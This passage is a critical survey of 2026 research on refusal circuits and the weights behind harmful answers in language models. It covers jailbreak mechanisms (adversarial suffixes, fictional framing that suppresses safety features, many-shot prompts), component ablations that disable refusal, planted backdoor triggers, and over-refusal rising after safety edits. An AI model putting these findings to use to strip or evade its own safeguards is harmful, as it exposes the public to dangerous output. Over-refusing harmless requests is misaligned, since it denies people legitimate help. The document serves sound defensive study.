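Chu and colleagues then strengthened the circuit without training. They doubled the output weights of the top 3% of detection heads and refusal heads. In some models, they also multiplied the output weights of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. For each model, they kept the combination that worked best in an earlier test.

The table shows the results before and after the edit. The attacks used adversarial suffixes, which the team re-optimised for each edited model. The borderline requests are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

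| Model | Safe responses under attack (%) | Refusals of borderline requests (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77 → 98 | 38.8 → 45.3 | 66.6 → 63.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53 → 87 | 69.4 → 64.2 | 47.6 → 43.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 → 62 | 31.6 → 48.3 | 59.1 → 55.8 |
| Guanaco 7B | 10 → 18 | 19.7 → 26.2 | 33.8 → 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30 → 70 | 18.8 → 28.0 | 74.0 → 71.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53 → 83 | 26.1 → 35.9 | 72.6 → 69.2 |

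The average rate of safe responses rose from 43.2% to 69.7%. The paper also gives 89% for the edited Qwen3, which would make the average 70.7%. It reports a 1.7% loss of accuracy across four benchmarks, although its individual scores show an average loss of about 2.0 percentage points. Qwen2.5 lost 7.7 points on a test of everyday physical reasoning, and Llama 2's perplexity rose from 11.62 to 18.35.

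Over-refusal rose in five of the six models, by 6.5 to 16.7 percentage points, so some of the gain in safety may come from the models more readily refusing anything that looks suspicious. An independent annotator who did not know which model had written each response judged 68% of responses safe before the edit and 94% after it, but had been instructed to count incoherent answers as safe.

The edit was less effective against attacks optimised against the edited model. The edited Mistral gave safe responses to 87% of the attack prompts built for the original model, but to 62% of those built for the edited one. The edit also gave some models little protection against an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request. Qwen2.5's rate of safe responses to that attack rose only from 4% to 20%, and Guanaco's from 0% to 6%.

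The improvement is also limited evidence for the circuit, because the team did not report the effect of scaling up random heads and neurons by the same amount. A method can protect a model well without identifying a circuit. In a comparison on three models, the edit averaged 98% safe responses and steering along the refusal direction averaged 83%. SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several altered copies of each prompt and combines the results, averaged 97% without access to the model's internals, but required about six times as much computation.

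Scaling these weights suppresses harmful answers more strongly without removing the knowledge behind them. Chu and colleagues did not test whether the circuit persists after further training.

### Finding circuits by optimisation

Chu's search depends on a definition of each role, such as attending to a harmful word. Yu and colleagues, who presented SafeSeek at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, let optimisation choose the components. They attach a switch to every attention head and neuron and adjust all the switches by gradient descent. In its simplest form, the search minimises

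loss = difference between the outputs of the full model and the reduced model + λ × number of components kept

A switch is either on or off, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. SafeSeek therefore gives each switch a hidden value between 0 and 1. It rounds that value when the model runs but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient.

For refusal, the search trains two sets of switches together. One is meant to leave a small circuit that refuses harmful requests by itself, and the other a large remainder that keeps the model's general abilities but no longer refuses. A penalty discourages overlap between the two. The search needs only 100 examples and takes about half an hour.

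Removing 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons from Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.8% to 96.9%, and from 7.9% to 81.5% on a separate benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. The model's MMLU score fell from 69.7% to 64.2%. Refusal therefore depends on a small part of the network, as the single-direction experiments had suggested. But as with Wollschläger's optimised directions, the search for these components may also find some that play little part in ordinary refusals.

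The evidence that the small circuit is sufficient for refusal is weaker. With only 0.32% of its heads and 1.38% of its neurons, Llama produced no harmful answers. But a model missing almost all of its heads and neurons may be unable to write a useful answer of any kind, and Yu and colleagues report no general ability scores for this circuit. They found this problem in a simplified version of their method, where attacks failed because the model had collapsed.

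SafeSeek can also remove an unwanted behaviour. The team planted backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In one test, a nonsense phrase made Llama refuse any request. Removing 0.42% of its neurons lowered the trigger's success rate from 100% to 0.0% on familiar data and 0.4% on new data, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 68.8% to 67.2%. A backdoor that made the model misclassify news articles was harder to remove, and its trigger still worked 30.1% of the time on new data. These backdoors came from brief training on 1,000 examples, so they may be easier to isolate than behaviour learned in pretraining. The results also do not show whether a little retraining would restore the backdoors.

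Locating a safety circuit can also help keep a model harmless during later training. Ordinary fine-tuning for helpfulness reduced the share of harmless responses on one benchmark from 95.0% to 89.3%. With the safety circuit protected, the share fell only to about 94.0%.

### Confining a weight update to a circuit

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used a circuit to decide where training may change a model. Their aim was to make it refuse one category of request without becoming more cautious about everything else. The five categories were crime, hate, sexual content, and unqualified health and legal advice. The method has four steps:

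1. Write pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the same topic and style.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each part of the MLPs' output affects refusal, and keep the top-ranked parts in every layer.
3. Train two copies of the model on the harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only the weights of the selected parts.
4. Add the difference between the copies to the original weights.

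If θ₀ stands for the original weights, and θ⁺ and θ⁻ for those of the refusing and complying copies, the edited weights are

θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

If a weight of 1.00 becomes 1.03 in the refusing copy and 0.98 in the complying one, the difference is 0.05, and with α = 1 the new weight is 1.05. If it becomes 1.03 in both copies, the difference is zero and the weight stays at 1.00. The subtraction therefore cancels changes unrelated to the choice between refusing and complying.

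Kasliwal and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Their circuit edit typically changed less than 5% of the weights. Refusal of harmful requests was between 1.0% and 64.6% before the edit, depending on the model and category, and between 24.4% and 93.8% after it. Refusal of ordinary harmless requests stayed at or below 10.6%. In the crime category, Llama 3.2 3B refused 80.4% of harmful requests and 1.8% of harmless ones after the circuit edit, compared with 80.8% and 37.4% after weight editing without a circuit. The circuit edit lowered MMLU by 6.0 points in this case, the largest drop in the two models where the team measured it.

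The team also made the same edit to the *lowest*-ranked parts of the model. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

| Category | Gemma 3 4B: circuit | Gemma 3 4B: lowest-ranked | Llama 3.2 3B: circuit | Llama 3.2 3B: lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.2 / 1.2 | 91.0 / 12.8 | 80.4 / 1.8 | 91.2 / 23.8 |
| Hate | 86.4 / 1.0 | 89.2 / 1.6 | 79.2 / 1.0 | 59.0 / 1.2 |
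| Health | 47.2 / 1.0 | 82.8 / 36.4 | 34.4 / 3.4 | 21.0 / 1.3 |
| Legal | 24.4 / 2.8 | 82.0 / 37.6 | 27.8 / 4.8 | 7.6 / 0.2 |
| Sexual | 93.8 / 4.6 | 84.6 / 15.4 | 52.0 / 6.2 | 12.8 / 1.0 |

In Gemma, editing the supposedly least important parts produced more refusal of harmful requests than editing the circuit did in four of the five categories. Training can evidently build refusal almost anywhere in this model, much as ROME could insert a fact at almost any layer. The main benefit of editing the circuit in Gemma was that it was more selective, since the other edit usually made the model refuse many more harmless requests. In Llama, editing the circuit was clearly better at producing refusal in every category except crime. All these results come from one random seed.

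### Auditing the methods that select components

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026), which shares two of C-ΔΘ's three authors, compared seven ways of ranking a model's components. Each component is a row of a weight matrix and produces one number in a layer's output. If a ranking is good, deleting the lowest-ranked rows should do little damage and deleting the highest-ranked ones should do a lot.

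Researchers often trust a ranking because repeating the search with different data gives the same order. The table shows the results of testing this assumption in Llama 3.1 8B. Agreement is a measure of how closely the ranking from 8 text samples matches the ranking from 128, where 1 means identical order.

| Ranking method | Agreement | Perplexity after deleting the lowest-ranked 30% of rows |
|---|---|---|
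| Size of weights × activations (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830.4 |
| The last two combined | 0.945 | 66.1 |

The two most consistent methods were by far the worst at identifying rows the model could do without. They look only at the size of a row's weights or activations, whereas the other three estimate how much the row affects the output. Chu and colleagues had found largely the same safety neurons and refusal heads when they repeated their search on random 80% samples of their prompt pairs. Their findings therefore don't depend on a few prompts, but this consistency is not evidence that the components cause refusal.

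Eswar and colleagues then compared matched harmful and harmless prompts to look for rows related to refusal. Deleting the selected rows made four chat models refuse more requests involving hate and crime, with few refusals of harmless requests and little loss of fluency. Deleting the same number of random rows from each layer did not increase refusals, which shows that the effect depends on which rows are deleted as well as their depth. Chu's removal test lacked this stricter control.

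The rows identified with integrated gradients and with layer-wise relevance propagation were largely different, yet both sets produced refusal. The better method depended on the model family. Many sets of rows can therefore have the same effect, and Eswar and colleagues do not claim that any of them is necessary or is *the* refusal mechanism. Any set that works is enough for an edit, but finding one does not show that the model normally uses it to refuse, or that disabling it would stop refusal.

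### Safety features held down by other features

Deleting weights can create refusal. One explanation is that some components normally suppress it. Swain and Dutta (2026) proposed in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that jailbreaks exploit this kind of inhibition.

Swain and Dutta worked with transcoder features, the units of attribution graphs. About 99% of these features are inactive on any given prompt, and most methods ignore them. A feature can be inactive because the prompt is unrelated to it or because other features cancel the input that would have activated it. Suppose features become active when their total input exceeds 1. A football feature that receives 0 from a request about weapons is inactive. A safety feature might receive 4 from the same request but −3.5 from features for fiction, because the user has presented the request as a story. Its total input is 0.5,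 so it is inactive too, although it would have been active without the fictional framing. Swain and Dutta call this a suppressed feature.

They rank features by a score called counterfactual activation potential (CAP):

CAP = drive × suppression × criticality

Drive measures how closely the residual stream matches the pattern that activates the feature. Suppression is the sum of the negative inputs from other active features. Criticality is the share of refusals that turn into harmful answers when the researchers switch the feature off. Measuring criticality for every feature would take far too long, so they first select 50 candidate features per model that are more active on refused requests than on harmless ones.

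A high score does not guarantee that a feature is strongly driven and strongly suppressed. Drive and suppression are standardised, so below-average values are negative, and two negative values multiply to a positive one. A feature with a drive of −1.5, a suppression of −1.5 and a criticality of 0.4 scores 0.9, the same as if the first two values were +1.5. The search also requires candidates to be active on some refused prompts, so it cannot find a safety feature that other features always keep inactive.

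Swain and Dutta tested the idea in three ways on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. First, they switched off each candidate separately on requests the model had refused. Depending on the model, this turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer for 78% to 100% of the candidates. Switching off the most influential feature did so in 82.5% of trials.

They then had another language model rewrite refused requests until the target model answered, and compared the features on the original and rewritten requests. They list results for ten features in each of three chat models. Activation fell in 20 of these 30 features, and suppression rose in 19 of those 20. In the most extreme case, suppression quadrupled and activation fell by 80%. This fits the hypothesis, but rewriting a prompt changes much more than suppression.

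The third test kept the prompt fixed and strengthened the features that suppress each safety feature. At the highest strength, the safety feature's activation fell by 42% on average and 29% of refusals became harmful answers. Strengthening random active features from the same layers lowered activation by 6% and changed 5% of refusals. Suppression can therefore weaken refusal with the request unchanged. But the strengthened features also affect the rest of the network, so the harmful answers may not result from the safety feature's lower activation. Repeating the test while holding the safety feature at its normal strength would show how much of the effect passes through it.

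A probe built on the three parts of the score separated refused harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.719 in Qwen3 8B. A refusal direction reached 0.453, and a probe on ordinary feature activations reached 0.421. Both baselines are worse than chance. This is surprising because simple probes detected harmful requests well in earlier studies, so the comparison is weak evidence of the new score's value.

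The reverse edit rarely brought back refusal on prompts that had already got past the model's safeguards, whether it weakened the suppressing features or restored a safety feature to its earlier strength. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features at once. If so, a defence would have to restore many of them together, which may be why Chu and colleagues generally got better results by strengthening several groups of components than by strengthening one.

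## 2026: the weights that harmful answers depend on

Studies of refusal explain what makes a model decline a request, but not what produces the harmful answer when it fails to refuse. The model may produce harmful answers using only weights that it also uses for harmless text, and then no edit could prevent them without damaging the model. But if harmful answers also depend on weights that the model hardly uses for harmless ones, an edit could target those weights.

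In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (first released in April 2026 and later revised), Orgad, Wei and colleagues searched for the weights that harmful answers depend on. Their method, behaviour-targeted attribution and pruning (B-TAP), sets selected weights to zero and tests which abilities suffer. It works on individual weights, whereas the searches for refusal circuits mostly switched off whole attention heads and neurons, each of which has thousands of weights.

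### Scoring a single weight

The team collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model. The loss L on an answer is its negative log probability, so a higher loss means that the model is less likely to write it. Each weight W then receives a score, averaged over the answers:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about −I, as in Marks and colleagues' estimate for SAE features. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.4 scores −0.2, so zeroing it raises the loss by about 0.2. This weight helps the model write the harmful answer, so it is a candidate for pruning. With a gradient of +0.4, the score would be +0.2 and zeroing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely, so the team does not prune weights with positive scores.

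A weight may also help with harmful answers only because it helps with all text. To protect such weights, the team computes the same product on harmless instructions and answers. They ignore its sign this time, because a strong effect in either direction suggests that the weight matters. They keep any candidate that ranks high on this second list and set the rest to zero.

The final set contained about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the initial list of candidates contained 0.004% of the weights. If the reported range applies to this model, at least three quarters of the candidates also mattered for harmless tasks.

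The score estimates the effect of removing one weight while the others stay the same. Removing thousands together could have a different effect, which has to be measured from the pruned model's behaviour.

### What pruning did to harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues tested three chat models with StrongREJECT, a classifier that rates an answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully compliant and useful for the harmful purpose). The table shows average scores before and after pruning.

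| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated request with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Long prompt full of invented compliant answers | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruning almost eliminated harmful answers to the first attack, but the other results were less consistent. With a moderate number of invented answers in the prompt, the pruned Llama scored 0.245, slightly above the original's 0.218. Fine-tuning on harmless data left the largest model with about two thirds of its original score.

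The strongest attack disabled refusal and also supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, so refusals cannot explain a low harmfulness score. On the requests used to choose the pruning settings, pruning could reduce harmfulness by 82% to 95% while losing at most 5 percentage points on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. A separate evaluation of the same attack with 150 prompts gave weaker results. Llama's harmfulness score fell by only about half, from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46.

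In these conditions, the pruned models often wrote incoherent or repetitive text instead of a usable answer, as models edited with DINM had. But the pruned models remained mostly competent elsewhere. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14B Qwen model. The largest loss was in following instructions.

Like Hase and colleagues, the team tested whether the choice of target mattered, using three comparisons:

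- Pruning random weights, matched to the chosen ones in number and size within each weight matrix, had almost no effect on harmfulness or general ability.
- Pruning the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness, but less than pruning the top-ranked ones did. The difference grew with the strength of the attack.
- Using the same method to remove factual knowledge also reduced harmful answers roughly in proportion, so the method does not make every ability look separable.

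The effect weakens gradually across the next-ranked weights, which suggests that the weights above the cut-off are not the complete mechanism.

### Weights shared between kinds of harm

The team tested whether each kind of harm depends on its own weights. They selected and pruned weights using one category, such as malware, then tested the model on another, such as privacy violations. They removed by hand any requests that belonged to both, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Pruning for one category substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others. The weights selected for different categories also overlapped, but almost none of them were among the weights selected for answering TriviaQA questions.

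The transfer between categories is good evidence that different harmful answers depend on some of the same weights. The small overlap with harmless tasks is weaker evidence of a separate mechanism, because the method excludes weights that matter for harmless instructions. A harmful answer also needs grammar, facts and ordinary reasoning. Orgad and colleagues accept this and claim only that the selected weights are necessary, not sufficient. When they kept these weights and set all the others to zero, the model collapsed.

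The shared weights may also represent something broader than harm. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models usually still answered, but the 14B model apologised first in 73.0% of cases and the 32B model in 45.9%. The original models never did. Harmful financial requests, such as those about insider trading, are common in safety training. The team therefore expects some damage to harmless topics close to those a model has learned to refuse.

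### Separation during training

Orgad and colleagues also asked when in training the ability to give harmful answers becomes separable from other abilities. They used OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. At each stage, they measured the largest percentage reduction in harmfulness that lowered the TriviaQA score by at most 5 percentage points.

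| Training stage | Opening words supplied (%) | Refusal also disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1 | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4 | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70.4 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 98.0 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 72.8 |

The middle column is an incomplete measure because pruning can reduce harmfulness just by making the model refuse more often. The model after DPO also started from a lower score, 0.28 compared with 0.59 after ordinary fine-tuning. The last column is a fairer comparison, since all three models started between 0.60 and 0.64. When the team disabled refusal, most of the apparent separation disappeared in the model before DPO, but most of it remained after DPO.

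The team calls this change *mechanistic compression*, meaning that harmful answers come to depend on a smaller set of weights that is easier to separate from the rest. This is compatible with the earlier finding that DPO bypassed GPT-2's toxic neurons without removing them. A model can keep its harmful knowledge while small changes elsewhere alter which weights it needs to express that knowledge.

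Results from other models support a link with safety training. Mistral 7B Instruct was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. With refusal disabled, pruning within the same limit reduced its harmfulness by only 12.2%. Two Qwen models with no chat training seemed to be an exception, because pruning reduced their harmfulness by more than 93% when the team supplied the opening words. But these models already refused or gave warnings in 40% to 48% of cases, so the team suspects their pretraining included some safety examples.

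None of this shows that DPO is the cause, because later checkpoints have had more training of every kind and the stages use different data. A controlled experiment would train copies of the same model for the same length of time, some with safety examples and some without.

Model size may also matter. In the Qwen2.5 family, pruning could not separate harmful answers from general ability in the 1.5B model, and in the 7B model it did so only with a considerable loss of general ability. The separation was clearest in the 14B and 32B models. However, the models could still refuse in this comparison, and the 32B model kept more of its harmfulness than the 14B model in the 150-prompt test. It is too early to assume that the method would work even better on much larger models.

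### Recognising harm without producing it

A model used to moderate content must be able to recognise and explain harmful content, even if it should never produce any. Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning left these abilities intact. They had to supply the opening words of each reply, because the pruned models refused even to discuss harmful requests.

| Ability | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
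|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful (%) | 99 → 100 | 99 → 90 |
| Harmless requests recognised as harmless (%) | 98 → 68 | 100 → 88 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

Both models could still judge and explain harm much better than they could produce it, which supports a real separation between these abilities. However, pruning also impaired recognition, and Llama now called almost a third of harmless requests harmful. Without the supplied opening, Llama refused all requests for an explanation and Qwen refused 99% of them. The pruned models would therefore be poor moderators in ordinary use, despite retaining much of their ability to judge and explain harm.

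Removing refusal had the opposite effect, leaving the models able to produce harmful content fluently but worse at explaining what was wrong with it. In one case, Qwen objected to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" might mean software for pirate-themed games. This extends Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal, because writing a harmful answer depends partly on different weights than judging or refusing the request does. The sets of weights selected for the four abilities overlapped little.

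The two mechanisms were also spread differently through the model. In all three models, weights in a narrow band of consecutive layers accounted for refusal, which therefore resembles a gate at one stage of the computation. The weights behind harmful answers were few but scattered, and the team found no comparable band for them. Pruning half of Llama's layers could match the full effect, but no half of either Qwen model's layers did.

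### Recovery after retraining

After fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples, the pruned models largely regained the ability to give harmful answers. Pruning had therefore mostly suppressed this ability, as RMU does.

The pruned models recovered only partly after retraining. A second model rated from 1 to 10 how much each answer would help a malicious user. Retrained models that had never been pruned had a median score of 9, while the pruned ones tended to score lower. Some of the pruned models' answers had the headings and numbered steps of a harmful guide but no usable content. When asked for a poem praising the genocide of the Second World War, the pruned Llama wrote one condemning it. StrongREJECT gave this poem 0.47, higher than the 0.36 it gave the original model's poem of praise, so its scores are unreliable for partly recovered models.

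The recovery may have been incomplete because pruning did some deeper damage, or because the training was too short. Longer training would help distinguish these possibilities, as would a comparison with a model that had never learned to give harmful answers.

### Pruning before harmful fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues applied the same method to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance and used its answers to score the weights. They then pruned the original model and fine-tuned it on the same kind of advice. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data.

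Pruning the selected weights reduced emergent misalignment for all three models and all three subjects, while pruning random weights did not. In most cases, pruning weights selected with one subject also reduced the misalignment caused by another. The pruned models still learned the narrow task and gave bad advice about as strongly as unpruned models did, even on the prompts used to compute the scores. When Nadaf removed a persona subspace, this prevented both the broad misalignment and learning of the narrow task, so pruning appears to separate the two better.

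This protection sometimes had side effects. After pruning with the sports data, the 14B Qwen model did significantly worse on programming tests. The team chose the pruning settings that gave the least misalignment on the same subject, so the transfer between subjects is more convincing than the results within one subject. With BLOCK-EM, the penalty on harmful features, misalignment gradually returned during longer training, so pruning needs to be tested with longer training too.

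Pruning the weights behind ordinary harmful answers before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less, so a developer could not count on it to prevent the problem. An earlier conference abstract of the study, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, had presented the compression of harmful weights as an explanation for emergent misalignment: if many kinds of harm share a few weights, training that engages them in one field could spread harm to others. The revised paper drops this explanation and treats the two problems as distinct.

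### A causal study that points to late layers

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) used activation patching instead of pruning to study Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their prompts came in matched pairs, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and one for a tutorial on making a book.

They ran the harmful prompt with one component's activation copied from the harmless run, then measured the indirect effect of that component M:

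IE(M) = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|

Each P is the model's probability distribution for the next token, and the vertical bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over the vocabulary. If the distance to the harmless distribution falls from 1.2 to 0.9 after patching, the indirect effect is 0.3. A negative effect means patching moved the output further from the harmless distribution.

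The effect was close to zero in middle layers, positive in late layers and negative in the last one. Late MLP blocks had much larger effects than attention blocks. Their effects reached about 0.15 in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct but only about 0.01 in Llama 3.2 3B. Ganguli and Moraffah propose that late MLPs generate harmful content along with a signal that marks it as harmful, and that a sparse set of neurons in the last layer uses this signal as a gate.

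The evidence for this gate is weak. Patching small groups of neurons changed the result by only about one part in ten thousand, with no clear peak. The study interprets this as a sign of sparsity, but it would also fit an effect spread over many neurons. Tests of single neurons in GPT-2 had understated that kind of effect.

Another problem is that some layers show effects near or below zero, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the experiment. According to the paper, the experiment replaces the hidden state of every token in a layer. All later layers would then receive exactly what they receive in the harmless run, so the output should match the harmless one whichever layer is replaced. The effects would make more sense if the experiment replaced only what each layer adds or did not match the tokens exactly.

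The measurement also doesn't cover the writing of a harmful answer. It covers only the next token, where a chat model may be starting to refuse. The bomb and book prompts also differ in subject, not just harmfulness. In the paper's detailed example, patching changed the most likely token from "calor" to "shelter". Ganguli and Moraffah describe this as bypassing the model's safeguards, but neither word clearly begins a refusal or an answer. A defence that steered late layers towards harmlessness improved results by about 4%, which modestly supports the proposed location.

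Orgad and colleagues' results instead suggest that harmful answers depend on weights in earlier layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, pruning the selected weights only in the second half of the layers left harmfulness at 0.67, the same as in the original model. Pruning those in the first half lowered it to 0.41. The two studies used different models, and a late layer can strongly affect the next token even if a complete answer depends on earlier weights. But only the pruning study measured complete harmful answers, so it gives more direct evidence of which layers they depend on.

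### Does safety occupy its own part of the weights?

Some defences try to protect a model during fine-tuning by identifying directions in its weights that encode safety and keeping later changes either away from them or within them. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tests the assumption behind these defences on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

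For each weight matrix, the team subtracted the base model's weights from those of the safety-trained model. A standard decomposition then ranked the directions in which safety training had changed the matrix most. If the columns of U are the top-ranked directions and Δ is the change from a later round of fine-tuning, then

part of Δ inside the subspace = UUᵀΔ

part of Δ outside it = Δ − UUᵀΔ

The team fine-tuned the models on mathematics, harmful answers or a mixture of the two, and kept only one part of the resulting change. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should affect harmfulness much more than mathematical ability.

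In Qwen2.5 1.5B, keeping the top quarter of the directions preserved about 43% of the improvement in mathematics and 46% of the increase in harmfulness. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen directions preserved about 20% of each. The top directions were therefore more influential than others, but not specifically for safety. Removing them from the change learned on mixed data lowered both mathematical ability and harmfulness, so this kind of filter could not discard the harm and keep the useful learning.

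Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the changes produced by each kind of training. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with fine-tuning on mathematics. This is evidence against a dedicated safety subspace, which should appear in both harmful fine-tuning and safety training because they push behaviour in opposite directions. General ability scores stayed stable in the two models where the team checked them, and over-refusal stayed low, so neither a loss of ability nor over-refusal explains the result.

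This study contradicts Orgad and colleagues less than its title suggests, because the two edits remove different things. Orgad's team found weights that they could separate from most harmless abilities. Consider a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (4, 5), where each row produces one output. Pruning can set the 3 to zero and leave the other three numbers unchanged. A projection of the kind Ponkshe's team used removes a whole direction from the outputs and leaves them all on a single line, so it cannot remove only the 3. A few scattered weights may therefore matter a great deal for harmful answers without forming any of the subspaces that Ponkshe's team tested. The decomposition also ranks directions by the total size of the change, and a few weights may contribute very little to that total.

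Ponkshe's team asked whether safety has a stable place in the weights that a developer could protect during further training, while Orgad's team asked which weights one finished model needs to produce harmful answers. Ponkshe's team accepts that steering can control refusal in a particular model, and limits its conclusion to linear subspaces. The pruned models produced harmful answers again after harmful fine-tuning, which fits the warning from Ponkshe's team that control over one version of a model may not survive further training.

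An experiment could connect the two results by holding the pruned weights at zero throughout harmful fine-tuning. If harmful answers still returned, that would show that other weights can take over and that protecting a fixed set is not enough. Ponkshe and colleagues cite two studies in which freezing the weights that support safety failed to keep models safe during fine-tuning. If the answers did not return, the pruned weights would be a more lasting bottleneck than either result has yet shown.
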